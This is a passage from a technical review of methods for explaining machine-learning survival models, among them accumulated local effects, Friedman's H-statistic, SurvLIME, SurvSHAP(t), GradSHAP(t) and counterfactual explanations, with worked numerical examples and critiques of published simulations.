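| 5 | 36 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 45 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The average differences in the three intervals are −0.03, −0.05 and −0.11. The running sum starts at 0 at 10 mm, and reaches −0.03 at 20 mm, −0.08 at 30 mm and −0.19 at 50 mm. To centre the curve, give each patient the running sum at the upper end of her interval. The average over the six is −0.10, and subtracting it gives the final values:

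| Tumour size | 10 mm | 20 mm | 30 mm | 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effect | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

In this model, increasing tumour size from 20 to 50 mm lowers predicted survival by 0.16. A marginal plot from the same table would show a drop of 0.47, from an average prediction of 0.88 for patients 1 and 2 at 20 mm to 0.41 for patients 5 and 6 at 50 mm. Most of that drop occurs because women with large tumours also have more positive lymph nodes. Subtracting two predictions for the same woman removes this influence, since her lymph nodes are the same in both.

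To write the method as a formula, let z₀ < z₁ < … be the ends of the intervals, and let nₖ be the number of patients in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The running sum up to zₘ is

A(t, zₘ) = Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (1/nₖ) × Σ [Ŝ(t | xⱼ = zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − Ŝ(t | xⱼ = zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]

where the inner sum covers the patients in interval k. The centred curve is

ALE(t, zₘ) = A(t, zₘ) − (1/n) × Σᵢ A(t, zₖ₍ᵢ₎)

where k(i) is the interval that contains patient i. In the limit of very narrow intervals, each difference becomes the slope of the prediction, and the sum becomes an integral of average slopes. The method never needs the slope itself, so it also works for forests, whose predictions change in jumps. For survival models, the analyst repeats the calculation at each time of interest.

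Accumulated local effects also take less computation than partial dependence, because each patient needs two predicted curves instead of one for every grid value. With 1,000 patients and 50 time points, that is 100,000 survival probabilities, compared with 1.25 million for partial dependence on a grid of 25 values. The number of intervals is a compromise, because wide intervals bring back unrealistic records, while narrow ones contain few patients and give a jagged curve. Predictors without a natural order, such as type of hospital, need an artificial one. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues describe the usual choice, which places categories next to each other if their patients have similar values of the other predictors.

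An accumulated curve is harder to interpret than it looks because its pieces come from different people. In the example, the drop between 30 and 50 mm comes from women with 8 and 11 positive nodes, and the model may predict a smaller drop for a woman with none. When predictors interact, the curve can even have a shape that applies to nobody. Suppose a model's prediction is x₁ × x₂, where both predictors average zero and have a positive correlation ρ. Each individual curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂. Patients near x₁ = z have an average x₂ of ρz, so the average slope there is ρz, and accumulating it gives the U-shaped curve ρz²/2. The partial dependence curve is flat, which hides the interaction but does not suggest a bend.

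For forests and networks with strongly correlated predictors, accumulated local effects are usually a safer choice than partial dependence, preferably with some individual curves to reveal interactions. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) cites an argument by the statistician Ulrike Grömping that partial dependence is the sounder concept. That view is defensible when the model extrapolates well.

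### Two nearly identical predictors

Langbein and colleagues compared partial dependence and accumulated local effects on 3,000 simulated patients. The predictors x₁ and x₂ were copies of one standard normal variable, each with a little independent noise added. The log-hazard was a baseline plus −4.5x₁ + 4.5x₂, so a higher x₁ lowers the hazard and a higher x₂ raises it to the same degree. A random survival forest's partial dependence curves were nearly flat, with effects on average predicted survival below 0.2. The accumulated local effects correctly rose strongly for x₁ and fell strongly for x₂.

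The forest's extrapolation caused the flat curves. Averaging the true one-year survival function in the same way gives a partial dependence curve that rises from about 0.12 at x₁ = −1 to about 0.77 at x₁ = 1. The forest could not reproduce this rise because its training data included no patients with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

It is unclear how much can be learned from these data about the separate effects of x₁ and x₂. The log-hazard depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁. A patient whose x₁ is one unit higher than another's almost always has an x₂ about one unit higher too, and so has nearly the same hazard. Langbein and colleagues write the noise in the predictors as N(0, 0.01). If 0.01 is the variance, the two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and typically differ by about 0.14. If it is the standard deviation, the correlation is 0.9999 and the typical difference is 0.014.

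In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 makes the standard error of each coefficient about 7 times as large as with uncorrelated predictors, and a correlation of 0.9999 about 70 times. The effect is much the same in a Cox model. With enough events, a Cox model could still estimate the coefficients of −4.5 and +4.5, but only because it assumes that the slope seen for tiny differences between x₁ and x₂ also holds for large ones. A forest does not make this assumption, which is impossible to test with the data.

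Accumulated local effects have a similar problem because they add up many small changes. For the true survival function at one year, the accumulated effect would rise by roughly 2.5 to 3 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, although no probability can change by more than 1. The sign of the curve is informative here, but its height does not describe a change any patient could undergo. The method does not fully avoid extrapolation either. With 20 equally filled intervals, the middle ones would be about 0.13 wide, which is close to the typical difference between the predictors at a correlation of 0.99 and nine times the typical difference at 0.9999.

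In clinical data, two predictors this similar are often measurements of the same thing, such as one protein measured by two laboratories. Replacing them with their average and their difference is then usually better. In the simulation, the average would have no effect and the difference would have a strong one, and the data can support both statements.

### Manipulated partial dependence plots

Because partial dependence uses unrealistic records, someone can also manipulate its plots. Xin and colleagues changed models of car insurance claims and of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants so that the models behaved differently for combinations of predictor values that hardly occur in real data. The resulting plots made a predictor look harmless, but the models kept almost all of their original predictions for real people, including the discriminatory ones.

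An accuracy check would not expose this because it uses real records, for which the predictions barely changed. A reviewer can compare the partial dependence curve with calculations that stay close to the data, such as accumulated local effects or the average prediction in each actual group. If only the partial dependence curve is flat, its flatness comes from records that match no real person. The simulation with two nearly identical predictors shows that a forest can also produce a misleadingly flat curve by accident, so the comparison is worthwhile even when nobody suspects manipulation.

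### Friedman's H-statistic

Individual curves can reveal an interaction, but checking every pair of predictors by eye takes too long. Friedman's H-statistic condenses each pair into one number. It compares the joint partial dependence on two predictors with the sum of their separate partial dependence curves:

H²ⱼₖ(t) = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(t, xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(t, xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(t, xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(t, xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Each function is first centred so that its average over the patients is zero. H² is 0 if the two predictors do not interact in the model, because the joint function then equals the sum of the separate ones. H² is 1 if the predictors affect predictions only in combination, in which case both separate functions are flat. Langbein and colleagues adapted H² to survival models by calculating it at each time and plotting the values as a curve.

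Take a model that predicts these five-year survival probabilities for four equally large groups:

| | Marker absent | Marker present |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Treated | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The overall average is 0.60. Average survival is 0.70 with treatment and 0.50 without, so the centred treatment values are +0.10 and −0.10. The centred marker values are +0.15 and −0.15. Adding the overall average and the two centred values predicts 0.85 for treated patients with the marker, which is 0.05 too low, and the sums for the other three groups are also off by 0.05. The numerator of H² is therefore 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The denominator is 0.20² + 0.10² + 0² + 0.30² = 0.14, so H² is about 0.07.

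This looks negligible, yet treatment adds 30 percentage points for patients with the marker and only 10 for the rest. Conversely, H² is 1 for a model that predicts 0.61 for two diagonally opposite groups and 0.59 for the other two, although a difference of 0.02 hardly matters. H² measures the interaction relative to the total effect of the two predictors, so anyone who reports it should also show the joint predictions, as in the table above, or a second-order accumulated local effects plot, which shows what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects.

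Langbein and colleagues tested the statistic on 3,000 simulated patients followed for up to 20 months. Three predictors each lowered the log-hazard by 0.5 per unit, and the product of x₁ and x₂ raised it by 3. For a random survival forest, the statistic for x₁ and x₂ climbed quickly to about 1 and stayed high. For x₁ and x₃, which do not interact in the hazard formula, it stayed below 0.25 but was not zero. In a Cox model without interaction terms, all values were close to zero.

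The simulated interaction was six times as large as the separate effects, so it was easy to find. With real data, it would be hard to know whether a value such as 0.2 is worth pursuing, because researchers have not agreed on thresholds for a weak or strong interaction, and the statistic can occasionally exceed 1. Researchers also lack a general test of whether a value is larger than chance would produce. The existing approach requires refitting the model without the interaction, which is often impossible for a forest or a neural network. Software may save time by calculating the statistic on a random sample of patients, but this makes the statistic less stable.

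Because the H-statistic is computed from partial dependence functions, correlated predictors can distort it too. It is best used to rank pairs of predictors for closer inspection, for instance as candidate interaction terms in a Cox model.

### Functional decomposition for survival

The H-statistic measures the strength of an interaction but not its direction, nor whether it changes over time. In their 2026 paper, Langbein and colleagues split the prediction itself into parts. Their method, SurvFD, writes any survival output F, such as the log-hazard or the survival function, as

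F(t|x) = f₀(t) + Σⱼ fⱼ(t|x) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ fⱼₖ(t|x) + …

The first term is the average prediction over all patients. The term fⱼ is the change in this average when predictor j is fixed at the patient's value. The term fⱼₖ is the change when both j and k are fixed, minus fⱼ and fₖ. Terms for larger groups of predictors are defined the same way, and all the terms add up to the patient's prediction.

SurvFD then classifies each part as time-independent if its value for given predictor values is the same at every t, and as time-dependent otherwise. In a Cox model with independent predictors, every part of the log-hazard except f₀ is time-independent. If a treatment first protects and later harms, its part is time-dependent and changes sign.

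One would hope that this sorting matches the formula that generated the data. Langbein and colleagues prove that it does for the log-hazard if the predictors are independent and their effects are either purely additive or linear, including products of predictors. Outside these conditions, a time-dependent interaction can make a separate effect look time-dependent as well. In their example, three independent standard normal predictors have the log-hazard

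ln h₀(t) + x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + t × x₁ × x₂²

Only the last term combines time with a predictor. Because x₂² averages 1, averaging this term over x₂ leaves t × x₁, and the part for x₁ alone becomes x₁² + t × x₁ − 1. This correctly describes how the average log-hazard changes with x₁, but x₁ has no time-dependent effect in patients whose x₂ is zero.

#### The effect of changing the scale

The choice of output scale has larger consequences. Even a Cox model without interaction terms has interactions on the hazard and survival scales. If only one pair of predictors has a time-dependent interaction on the log-hazard scale, their individual effects can also become time-dependent on the hazard and survival scales, as can interactions that include a third predictor. A reader therefore cannot tell from a survival plot alone which effect changes over time on the log-hazard scale.

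The scale also matters for the H-statistic of x₁ and x₃ in the earlier simulation. Langbein and colleagues treated the value, which was below 0.25, as an error in the forest. But they calculated it from survival probabilities, and on that scale even the true model has some interaction between x₁ and x₃. Part of the value may therefore reflect a real interaction.

#### Correlated predictors again

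With correlated predictors, the analyst must also decide how to average over the predictors that are not fixed. Partial dependence averages over all patients and describes the model, whereas marginal plots average over similar patients and describe the data. Langbein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a predictor x₃ that does not affect the hazard but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, whose effect changes over time. Averaging over all patients correctly showed no effect of x₃, but averaging over similar patients showed a time-dependent effect because x₃ carries information about x₁.

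Methods that split a model's prediction into parts for its predictors generally average over all patients. This keeps the explanation faithful to the model but can still produce surprising parts when predictors are correlated. In one simulation with a time-dependent interaction between x₁ and x₃, the average part attributed to x₁ for one simulated patient rose from −0.62 with uncorrelated predictors to 1.78 at a correlation of 0.9. Langbein and colleagues say the interaction was partly misattributed to x₁.

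Suppose the interaction is b × x₁ × x₃, and both predictors have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Its average over real patients is bρ. With x₁ fixed and x₃ averaged over everyone, its average is 0. The decomposition subtracts the first average from the second, so it gives x₁ a part of −bρ, which is the same for every patient. If b changes with time, so does this part. This part appears even when the analyst decomposes the true log-hazard, so a better model would not remove it.

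### Shapley interactions

A decomposition with p predictors has 2ᵖ parts, or more than a million for 20 predictors. In the same paper, Langbein and colleagues introduce SurvSHAP-IQ, which condenses these parts into one term for each predictor and one for each pair of predictors, separately for each patient and time. It extends Shapley values, which divide one patient's prediction among the predictors but have no terms for interactions.

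For a treated patient with the marker in the table above, predicted survival is 0.90. The average prediction is 0.60 with neither predictor fixed, 0.70 with treatment fixed and 0.75 with the marker fixed. The interaction is

0.90 − 0.70 − 0.75 + 0.60 = 0.05

The prediction then splits into an average of 0.60, plus 0.10 for treatment, 0.15 for the marker and 0.05 for their interaction. Ordinary Shapley values would give half of the 0.05 to each predictor. With more than two predictors, SurvSHAP-IQ calculates the same four-term difference with each possible set of the other predictors already fixed, and takes a weighted average. The method has no separate terms for interactions between three or more predictors, so it spreads them over the single and pairwise terms.

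#### Simulations

Langbein and colleagues tested SurvSHAP-IQ on ten hazard formulas, each with three predictors and 1,000 simulated patients. Some formulas contained only linear effects, while others added nonlinear effects, interactions or effects that changed over time. For the true log-hazard, the terms matched the theory, including where time dependence in an interaction carried over into a separate effect. For the true hazard and survival functions, even the simplest formula produced interactions.

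They also explained models fitted to the simulated data. For a formula with curved effects and two interactions, boosted trees had a C-index of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a Cox model without interaction terms. The explanation of the boosted trees resembled that of the true survival function. Over all ten formulas, the terms added up to the fitted models' predictions with a relative error below 0.015, although this does not show that the models learned the right effects.

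#### Patient data

In a forest fitted to data from 1,151 people with HIV, SurvSHAP-IQ showed a strong interaction between the CD4 cell count and the Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities. Langbein and colleagues suggest that a Cox model might benefit from including this interaction. Using the method this way is sensible if the added term also improves the Cox model on other patients. It may not, because an interaction in predicted survival may disappear on the log-hazard scale.

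The same caution applies to Langbein and colleagues' analysis of uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. They explained boosted trees trained on 150 patients, which had a C-index of 0.93 on those patients and 0.76 on 77 others. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative, which they interpret as redundancy between the two. Measuring effects on the survival scale could alone produce a negative interaction. If two favourable factors each halve the hazard, and survival is 0.50 without them, it is 0.71 with one and 0.84 with both. Adding the two gains would give 0.91, so the interaction is −0.07 even though neither factor changes the other's hazard ratio.

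By contrast, in a forest for breast cancer survival with 76 predictors, 70 of them genes, none of the 2,850 possible pairs of predictors ranked among the 76 most important terms. Langbein and colleagues see this as support for an additive Cox model, but the support is weak because the data covered only 144 patients, and a forest can hardly learn interactions between genes from so few.

They also explained a version of DeepHit that combined microscope images of breast tumours with eight clinical predictors, trained and tested on 990 patients. For one patient at 4.24 years, they found interactions between image regions and between clinical predictors, but none between an image region and a clinical predictor. Some of the image interactions changed when they explained the probability of death in that time interval instead of the survival probability. DeepHit does not use a hazard formula like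 the Cox model's, so the choice of scale can matter even for models the theory does not cover.

The exact calculation uses every subset of the predictors, so it is practical only for up to about ten predictors. For the 76 predictors in the gene data, Langbein and colleagues sampled 32,768 subsets instead. Of the sampling methods they compared, the regression-based one was the most accurate, but it became unstable unless there were clearly more sampled subsets than terms to estimate.

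## Explaining the prediction for one patient

Suppose a forest predicts a five-year survival of 0.30 for a 78-year-old woman with nine positive lymph nodes. Its average prediction over all patients is 0.70, and her doctor wants to know why hers is so much lower. Individual curves show how her prediction would change as each predictor varies alone, but they do not divide the 0.40 gap among her predictors.

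Researchers have adapted three kinds of explanation to this task. A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the black box's predictions for cases close to the patient. An attribution splits her prediction into a contribution from each predictor. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to her record that would raise the prediction. All three take the prediction as given, so the doctor cannot use them to check whether 0.30 is right.

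### SurvLIME: a local Cox model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a linear model to a black box's predictions around a single case. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, extended it to survival models by fitting a Cox model instead. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard Λ₀(t) from the training data with the Nelson–Aalen formula.
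2. Generate artificial patients at random close to the real one. Kovalev and colleagues used 1,000 points within a distance of 0.5.
3. Let the black box predict a cumulative hazard curve for each of them.
4. Give each artificial patient a weight that falls with distance d from the real one. The original weight is 1 − √(d/0.5), which is 0.5 at a distance of 0.125 and 0.05 at a distance of 0.45.
5. Find the coefficients b that bring the Cox curves Λ₀(t) exp(b·x) as close as possible to the black box's curves, on weighted average.

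The last step compares logarithms of the curves. It minimises

Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ² [ln Λ(tⱼ|xₖ) − ln Λ₀(tⱼ) − b·xₖ]² (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)

where xₖ is an artificial patient, wₖ is her weight, tⱼ are the event times, and vₖⱼ is a correction for working with logarithms. Because b enters linearly, this is a weighted least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly.

If the coefficient for lymph nodes is 0.1, nine nodes add 0.9 to the patient's log-hazard in the surrogate. The output looks like a Cox regression, but the surrogate is fitted to the black box's predictions, not to observed events. An analyst can generate any number of artificial patients, so a standard error from this fit would not measure uncertainty about the effect in the population.

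Kovalev and colleagues first tested SurvLIME on Cox models treated as black boxes, and it closely recovered their coefficients. They also trained a Cox model on a mixture of two simulated populations with different effects. SurvLIME's coefficients matched the fitted model rather than the populations, which is correct because the method is meant to explain the model.

### Weaknesses of SurvLIME

The neighbourhood is hard to choose. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues point out that the SurvLIME paper neither justifies its radius and weights nor compares them with alternatives. A distance of 0.5 could mean half a year of age or half a lymph node, unless the analyst first puts the predictors on a common scale. A forest's predictions change only at its cut points, so a small neighbourhood may contain no change, while a large one includes patients quite unlike the one being explained.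 Drawing points at random from a sphere also produces impossible patients, such as one with a value of 0.3 for a predictor that can only be 0 or 1.

The result also depends on the random draw of artificial patients, so two runs can rank the predictors differently. Kovalev and colleagues describe the important predictors as "very unstable" for forests trained on 10 to 40 observations, but that is a separate problem because they changed the training data each time, and forests trained on so few observations differ a lot from one another.

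SurvLIME's surrogate model assumes proportional hazards near the patient. The simulated treatment is protective at first and harmful later. A forest can predict this reversal, but SurvLIME describes the treatment's effect with a single coefficient. A coefficient near zero could then mean that the treatment does nothing or that its early and late effects cancel out.

The published formula also has no intercept, and its baseline describes the whole training set. The term b·x therefore has to account for how far the patient's curve lies from the baseline, as well as for how predictions change around her. Suppose age is the only predictor, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A patient at +2 has a log cumulative hazard 1 above the baseline at all times, and the forest's predictions do not vary with age near her. The best fit is still b ≈ 0.5, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. A reader would conclude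 that another standard deviation of age raises her hazard by 65%, even though age has no local effect on the forest's predictions. Using the patient's own predicted curve as the baseline, and measuring all predictors as differences from her values, would avoid this error.

The second problem is that the correction v = Λ/ln Λ is undefined when the cumulative hazard Λ is 1 (a survival probability of 0.37) and very large nearby. Its square is about 460 at Λ = 1.05 but only 8 at Λ = 2, so a few time points can dominate the fit.

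### Variants of SurvLIME and SurvNAM

Several variants modify SurvLIME. SurvLIME-Inf minimises the largest gap between the curves instead of the average squared gap, and it does better with small training sets, according to the review by Langbein and colleagues. SurvLIME-KS puts bounds around the predicted curves to make the explanation less sensitive to outliers and small samples. SurvBeX replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator, which is related to Kaplan–Meier but gives more weight to similar patients.

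SurvNAM, the neural additive surrogate described earlier for a whole model, can also explain the prediction for one patient. Utkin and colleagues train it on artificial patients similar to that person, which gives each predictor a curve instead of a single slope. Effects therefore don't have to be linear, but the hazards stay proportional because the curves are still part of a Cox formula. An optional lasso penalty flattens the curves of unimportant predictors.

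### SurvSHAP(t): dividing the gap at each time

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a prediction, the players are the predictors and the winnings are the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, apply this to the survival function, separately at each time. (A different method called SurvSHAP, without the t, explains which patients fall into which group of similar predicted curves.)

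Suppose the forest uses only age and the number of positive nodes. With only her age known, the average prediction is the partial dependence at age 78, and with only her nodes known, it is the partial dependence at nine nodes. At five years, this gives:

| What is known about the patient | Average predicted survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| Age | 0.60 |
| Nodes | 0.50 |
| Age and nodes | 0.30 |

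If we learn her age first, the prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so age contributes −0.10. If we learn her nodes first, adding age lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30, so age contributes −0.20. The Shapley value for age is the average of these two contributions, −0.15. For nodes, the two contributions are −0.20 and −0.30, which average −0.25. The two Shapley values add up to −0.40, the change from 0.70 to 0.30.

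Together, the two predictors lower predicted survival by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method assigns half of this interaction to each. Age's contribution of −0.15 therefore understates how much her prediction changes when age is left out. The table gives 0.50 when only her nodes are known, a rise of 0.20, whereas subtracting age's contribution would give 0.45.

With p predictors there are p! possible orders, and the contribution of predictor j at time t is

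φⱼ(t) = (1/p!) × Σ over all orders [e(t, predictors up to and including j) − e(t, predictors before j)]

where e(t, …) is the average predicted survival at time t with those predictors known. At every time, the average prediction plus all the contributions equals the patient's predicted survival. Repeating the calculation over time turns each contribution into a curve.

Ten predictors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, although they form only 1,024 subsets. One shortcut is to sample orders at random. Another, called KernelSHAP, runs a weighted regression in which each row is a subset and the outcome is the average prediction when the predictors in that subset are known. A subset of s predictors gets the weight (p − 1)/[C(p,s) × s × (p − s)], where p is the total number of predictors and C(p,s) is the number of subsets of size s. With four predictors, the weight is 0.25 for subsets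 of one or three and 0.125 for subsets of two. Since the rows and weights do not depend on time, a single calculation covers all time points.

#### Reading the curves

All survival curves start at 1, so every contribution starts at zero. Even in a Cox model, a contribution then usually grows, and it shrinks again if nearly everyone has had the event. Krzyziński and colleagues show a heart failure patient whose ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) lowered predicted survival increasingly over time. They interpret this as ejection fraction becoming more important, but a constant hazard ratio can produce the same pattern. A contribution that changes sign is better evidence of an effect that varies over time, unless it stays close to zero throughout.

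Krzyziński and colleagues also divide each contribution by the sum of all absolute contributions at that time, which gives −0.375 for age and −0.625 for nodes in the example. In their Cox model, these shares were nearly constant over time. The shares are less useful soon after time 0, when all the contributions are tiny and small errors produce large shares. Krzyziński and colleagues rank a patient's predictors by the area between each contribution curve and zero, counting parts below zero as positive. A treatment that helps at first and later harms therefore ranks as important, but the ranking does not show that its effect reversed.

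The explanation depends on whom the patient is compared with. Her age lowers the prediction by 0.15 relative to the average of all patients, but it would contribute almost nothing if she were compared with other women in their late seventies, and most of the gap would then come from her nodes. A doctor who asks why the curve is low probably has a comparison in mind, so the analyst should find out what it is and state it with the result.

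Correlated predictors cause the same trouble as in partial dependence plots, because the averages behind the contributions use the same kind of unrealistic records.

#### The comparison with SurvLIME

Krzyziński and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated datasets of 1,000 observations. Event times followed a Cox model in which only two of five predictors mattered. For each test case, they ranked the predictors by the absolute value of coefficient times predictor value in a fitted Cox model, and treated this as the correct order. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with that order, where 1 is perfect agreement.

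| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Predictors centred away from zero | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t) did clearly better on both datasets, even though the reference ranking favours SurvLIME, because SurvLIME's coefficients were ranked in the same way. Shapley values measure a predictor's contribution relative to its average. In the second dataset, one important predictor averaged −8. For a case with that value, the predictor is still important in the reference ranking, but its Shapley value is close to zero. Some of the disagreement in the second row is therefore not an error of SurvSHAP(t).

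For forests trained on the same data, the predictors have no correct order, so Krzyziński and colleagues used permutation importance instead. In the first dataset, SurvLIME put each of the five predictors in each place about equally often, as a random ranking would. SurvSHAP(t) usually ranked the important predictors highest.

Another simulation tested whether the contributions reveal an effect that changes direction. The first of five predictors lowered the hazard at the start and raised it later. Its contribution was positive for at least 5% of the period and negative for at least 5% in 95% of cases with a forest, and in none with a Cox model. But in the forest, the same was true for 48% of cases of a predictor that was practically pure noise, because its contributions hovered around zero. The size of a contribution therefore matters as much as its change of sign. Krzyziński and colleagues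 add that the forest had attributed part of the changing effect to other predictors.

Krzyziński and colleagues also explained a forest and a Cox model for 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan. In the forest, the most important predictor for 260 of them was either ejection fraction or serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function. For one patient, the two models disagreed about the effect of platelets. The researchers suggest that a physician could use such a comparison to decide which prediction is more adequate. The physician may know of a reason to distrust one of them, but a prediction that agrees with medical expectations can still be inaccurate. Its accuracy can only be tested against outcomes in other patients.

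#### Median-SHAP

Some models predict only a survival time. These times are often skewed by a few patients who live much longer than the rest, so the average prediction may not describe a typical patient. Median-SHAP replaces the averages with medians. Langbein and colleagues note in their review that its contributions may not add up to the gap, and that few survival models used in practice predict only a time.

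### GradSHAP(t) for neural networks

SurvSHAP(t) needs predictions for many subsets of predictors, which is slow for a network with dozens of inputs and impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. For neural networks, faster explanations can use the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, which standard software can calculate for all inputs in one pass.

The gradient alone shows how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed to it. If predicted survival falls steeply with each additional node, the gradient is large even for a patient with an average number of nodes, whose node count doesn't explain any difference from the average prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the patient's value gives a rough contribution relative to an input of zero. This works poorly for curved functions, and a laboratory value of zero may indicate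 a medical emergency rather than a neutral baseline.

GradSHAP(t), which Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) introduced in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, compares the patient with real people from the data. It picks a random reference person, moves in a straight line from her predictor values to the patient's, and averages the gradients along the way. Multiplying the average gradient for a predictor by the difference in that predictor gives its contribution. The method then averages over many reference people:

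φⱼ(t) = average over x̃ and α of (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) × ∂f(t | x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xⱼ

Here f is the network's output, x̃ is the reference person, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line.

Suppose predicted survival is 0.9 − 0.1ab for two predictors a and b. A reference person with a = 1 and b = 1 has a prediction of 0.8, and a patient with a = 2 and b = 3 has a prediction of 0.3. The slope with respect to a is −0.1b. Along the straight line from the reference person to the patient, b averages 2, so this slope averages −0.2. Multiplying by the difference of 1 in a gives a contribution of −0.2. The slope with respect to b is −0.1a, which averages −0.15 along the same line, and multiplying by the difference of 2 in b gives −0.3. The contributions add up to −0.5, the difference between the two predictions. Shapley values are the same here, but the two methods can differ for more complicated functions.

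#### Speed and accuracy

Langbein and colleagues compared GradSHAP(t) with SurvSHAP(t) on simulated data, using DeepSurv, DeepHit and CoxTime networks (CoxTime is a Cox-type network that takes time as an extra input). GradSHAP(t) was faster at every number of predictors they tried, and its advantage grew with that number. They measured accuracy by how closely the contributions added up to the gap. With 5 to 50 points along each line, GradSHAP(t) came close to SurvSHAP(t)'s accuracy, and using more points improved accuracy but took longer. In a test with five predictors of increasing importance and 300 cases, the two methods produced almost the same rankings, in line with the simulated effects. SurvLIME's rankings were again much less consistent.

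These results make GradSHAP(t) the better choice for large networks. It does not work for forests, because their predictions change in jumps and have a slope of zero between them.

The paper gives another example of a wrong effect that accuracy scores did not show. In simulated data with an effect that reversed over time, DeepSurv had the highest C-index at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for CoxTime and 0.805 for DeepHit. The gradients showed the reversal in CoxTime and DeepHit but not in DeepSurv, which assumes proportional hazards.

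#### Images and clinical predictors together

Langbein and colleagues applied the method to a version of DeepHit that predicts survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The model used a microscope image of tumour tissue, age, sex, IDH gene mutation and 1p/19q codeletion, the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. They trained it on 1,239 samples, and it reached a C-index of 0.713 on 266 others.

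For a 43-year-old man with the IDH mutation but without the codeletion, predicted survival was above average in the early months and below average later. The mutation, which is known to be associated with a better prognosis, raised the prediction at all times, but less towards the end. The image's pixels together lowered the prediction throughout. Maps of the pixel contributions at several times highlighted mainly cells that lowered the prediction.

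The sum is useful because it shows how much the network relied on the image compared with the genetic tests. The maps are harder to use because they show where the network found something unfavourable but not what it was (for example, the shape of the cells, their density or the staining of the slide). The paper does not test whether pathologists would recognise the highlighted cells as signs of a bad prognosis. Langbein and colleagues stress that none of the contributions are causal effects.

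### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of asking why a curve is low, a patient may ask what would have to be different for it to be higher. A counterfactual explanation answers with the smallest change to her predictors that lifts the prediction to a chosen target. Kovalev and Utkin (2020), in *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, define the target as a gain of at least r in the mean time to the event. If m(x) is the area under the predicted survival curve, the method searches for the record z that

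minimises the distance ‖z − x‖, subject to m(z) − m(x) ≥ r

For a Cox model, the mean time depends on the predictors only through b·z and falls as b·z rises. The condition therefore becomes an upper limit on b·z, and an exact solution is easy to calculate. For example, if the coefficients are 0.4 for age and 0.3 for tumour size, both measured in standard deviations, and b·z must fall by 0.5, the nearest solution lowers age by 0.8 and tumour size by 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5. Changing tumour size alone would require a reduction of 1.67, which is a larger distance. The method therefore produces small changes to many predictors rather than a large change to one, and here those changes include a lower age, which the patient cannot achieve.

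For other models, Kovalev and Utkin use particle swarm optimisation, which moves 2,000 candidate solutions through the space of predictor values for 1,000 rounds, drawing each towards the best points found so far. On simulated data with two predictors and a Cox model, its solution was practically identical to the exact one. For a forest with 20 predictors, it found closer counterfactuals than a search through a million random points. In one example, the swarm's counterfactual was at a distance of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for the random search.

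In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues apply five criteria to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual should reach the target, stay close to the original, change few predictors and describe a plausible person, and the method should offer several alternatives. They find that Kovalev and Utkin's method meets only the first two. They also object to using mean survival time as the target because it hides how effects change over time. The mean also depends on the end of the survival curve, where few patients remain, and Kovalev and Utkin have to assume a time at which survival drops to zero. A gain in five-year survival or in restricted mean survival time would be a better target.

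#### Restricting what may change

Survival counterfactuals have received little attention since, and the most recent method is for machines. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in recent operation that would lengthen a machine's predicted remaining life. The user marks which predictors may change. The search penalises large changes, abrupt jumps over time and values far from the training data. A final step restores the original values of each predictor in turn and keeps them if the prediction still meets the target.

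On real data from Scania trucks, the method reached the target of a 5% longer predicted life in only 37.9% of cases, and a 50% target in 15.2%. On simulated jet engines, it reached the 5% target in 73% of cases in one dataset and 92% in another. A failure can be informative, since it may mean that no realistic change would reach the target.

On average, the explanations for trucks changed 84% of the editable predictors at the 5% target, which Karazian and colleagues attribute to dependencies among the predictors. But this average includes failed searches, which count as changing every editable predictor because the final step cannot restore any of them when the target is out of reach. Among successful searches, the average is roughly 58%. About 95% of the results passed the plausibility check, but the check covers only the editable predictors, so it cannot detect values that make no sense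 in combination with the fixed ones.

In medicine, age, sex, genetic markers and tumour size at diagnosis would be fixed, which leaves treatment and a few habits as the predictors that can change. Misreading an association as causal does the most harm for these changeable predictors.

#### Why "had the dose been higher" is not a causal statement

Kovalev and Utkin illustrate their method with a patient whose treatment failed "because of a small dose of the medicine (one tablet)". They say that with three tablets, the mean time would have reached the required value. The calculation shows only that the model predicts a longer time for a record with three tablets and otherwise the same values.

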